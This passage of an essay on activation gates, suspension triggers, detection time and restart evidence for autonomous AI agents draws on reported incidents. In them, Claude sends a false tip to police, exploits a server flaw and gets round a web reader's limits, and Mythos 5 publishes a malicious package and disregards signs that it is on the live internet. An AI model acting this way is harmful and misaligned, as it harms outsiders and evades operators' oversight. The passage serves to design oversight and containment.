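A test needs its own activation gate if the agent will run unattended and could reach anything outside the test environment. The gate can be short. Someone should check directly that the test is isolated, set limits on spending and time, and confirm that a monitor can end the run. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

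### What Anthropic has restarted

Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations were running again by 31 August. Anthropic now follows the same rules that it set for its partners:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and staff verify this before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision.
- Testers confirm that the exercise has a solution.
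- The prompt states what the model may and may not do. It gives limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a description of the surroundings may turn out to be false.
- A monitor that knows these limits watches throughout, ends any run that breaks them and alerts a person.

These conditions are much better than those of the original tests, and each responds to something that went wrong. They also show the limits of learning from known incidents, because when Anthropic restarted the evaluations, it had not yet discovered that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company took more than two months to find out.

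That tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got round the limits of its web-page reader. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern reported.

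There appears to be no public report that Anthropic had restored this access by early December, or of the conditions for restoring it. The August rules would be a reasonable start, but they may not be enough. A monitor that looks for attempts to escape a sandbox could easily miss a model filling in a form, because that is ordinary activity on a website. For exercises like the one that produced the tip, the agent could work on saved copies of web pages. If an evaluation needs the live internet, the operator could let the agent read a fixed list of sites and block it from sending any information.

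### Triggers for suspension

An operator who waits for an incident to decide what should stop the agent will decide under pressure. It is better to write the triggers into the original approval and let software act on them, as in Soei's automatic demotion.

For severe harm, one event should be enough to withdraw permission. The overnight refund agent should stop immediately if it makes a forbidden payment, looks for another route after a fault, or reaches a system outside its permissions, even if the attempt fails. The suspension should also cover every configuration that might share the cause. In Anthropic's case, that meant at least every exercise from the same partner.

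Lesser failures need a threshold, because even a good agent makes some mistakes. The shop checks 350 of the refund agent's decisions a week and returns the agent to supervised use if seven or more are wrong refunds.

| True rate of wrong refunds | Chance that the agent loses permission in a given week |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% (the limit) | 6% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 3% | 90% |

The trigger almost never stops an agent that performs as well as this one did in testing. It usually catches an error rate of 3% within a week, but takes nearly two weeks on average to catch a rate of 2%. By then the agent will have made about 50 wrong refunds, worth less than $2,000 in total at the average refund value, which the shop can afford. If each error exposed a customer's private data, the shop would instead need a trigger that stops the agent after a single error.

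### Time to detection

The harm from a failure depends on how long it continues as well as how often it happens. The refund agent can pay out at most $5,000 a night, and staff check its work by noon. If they checked once a week, the same agent with the same error rate could lose $35,000 before anyone noticed a fault.

The gate should therefore include a limit on how long a failure can continue before a person or software stops it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do. Anthropic's record in 2026 supports this. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and the company found it in August. Anthropic began looking for such incidents only in July, after OpenAI disclosed one.

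How quickly an operator must respond depends on the harm. The public repository removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. If an agent can do lasting damage in minutes, people reviewing its actions the next morning can only learn what happened, so the operator needs a control that blocks the damaging action before it takes effect.

An operator can measure detection time by planting a harmless imitation of a failure, without warning the staff, and timing their response. The operator should also make its agents easy to trace. Mitchell points out that until someone traces a false message to its source, nobody can warn the people it may have misled. If the tip had named Anthropic and given a contact address, the police could have reported the problem in July.

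### Requalification and expiry

A newer model can be safer in one situation and more dangerous in another. Anthropic reran the step at which Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, this time with Opus 5, which held back every time. At the corresponding step in the research model's run, Opus 5 almost always went ahead, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. These single-turn tests don't establish which model is safer overall, but they are a good reason to retest every firm limit after an upgrade, even if the new model does better on average.

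AISI's results suggest that a more capable agent may defeat an unchanged monitor. An operator should therefore requalify the monitor as well, by testing it on the new agent before the upgrade goes live.

When an agent gets a new tool, whatever it can reach with that tool needs new tests, both with the tool alone and in combination with its other tools. An increase in scale matters even if the agent stays the same, because it weakens the checks on the agent. The shop's staff review 50 of 200 decisions a night, or 25%. If the volume rises to 2,000 and the shop hires no more reviewers, they will see 2.5%.

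Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them, as when customers ask for different things, attackers learn, or staff who knew how to stop the agent leave. An expiry date forces a review even when no single event has prompted one. When the date passes, the agent should switch off unless someone renews the approval, and the renewal should include a fresh search of past transcripts. If approval for Anthropic's exercises had expired after 90 days, a review in spring might have found the January incident before the others.

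The ninety-day period is a judgement call. A model that changes every month needs a shorter one, while a simple agent could have a longer one if other software enforces its payment limits.

### Stricter evidence for a restart

A serious failure shows that the operator's original tests missed something, so passing them again is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again after the company repaired the software and resumed the service.

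Before restarting the system, the operator should find the cause of the failure, test the repair on new variations of the failure, and search for related failures elsewhere. The system should restart with less access than before, and someone outside the team that made the repair should approve the restart.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Environments that needed fixing had to pass a new certification before returning to use. The freeze was a significant sacrifice for a company in a race, so it is useful evidence that a developer can impose a demanding restart condition on itself. However, the freeze didn't catch every flawed environment or cover the evaluations that caused trouble that summer.

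Anthropic could not identify a single reason why Mythos 5 explained away the signs that it was on the real internet. More training in respecting boundaries seems to help, and the newer models did severe harm in about a third of the simulated exercises, down from four-fifths. That is a large improvement, but the new rate would still fail any firm limit on severe harm. When the cause is unclear and training has not reduced the harm enough, the restart has to depend on containment that works even if the model behaves badly again.

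### What only real use can reveal

A good argument against making the tests before activation much longer and stricter is that monitored use in a limited setting reveals failures nobody would have thought to test for, as it did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model. An operator who insists on finding every failure in advance will wait indefinitely and learn little. Anthropic describes building tests that represent real use as an open research problem, and it wrote some of its best new scenarios by copying incidents that had already happened.

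The argument is convincing when the operator can undo the first failure. A shop can learn a lot from a refund agent capped at $500 a night while risking little money, and an operator can learn even more from a coding agent on a disposable machine. The use must actually be limited, though, and the monitoring must be able to intervene. AISI's runs with live internet access showed what Mythos 5 would do, but some of the consequences fell on outsiders who had never agreed to take part.

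If the first failure could kill someone, release a dangerous secret or destroy the only copy of something valuable, learning from it comes too late for those it harms. Monitored use can begin only behind a barrier that the operator has already tested by trying to break it. For example, an agent that will eventually control a chemical process can spend months sending commands to a simulator, making all its early mistakes there while people run the plant. The simulator will leave out some of what happens in a real plant, so the first live commands still need a person watching and a separate safety system that the agent can't override.
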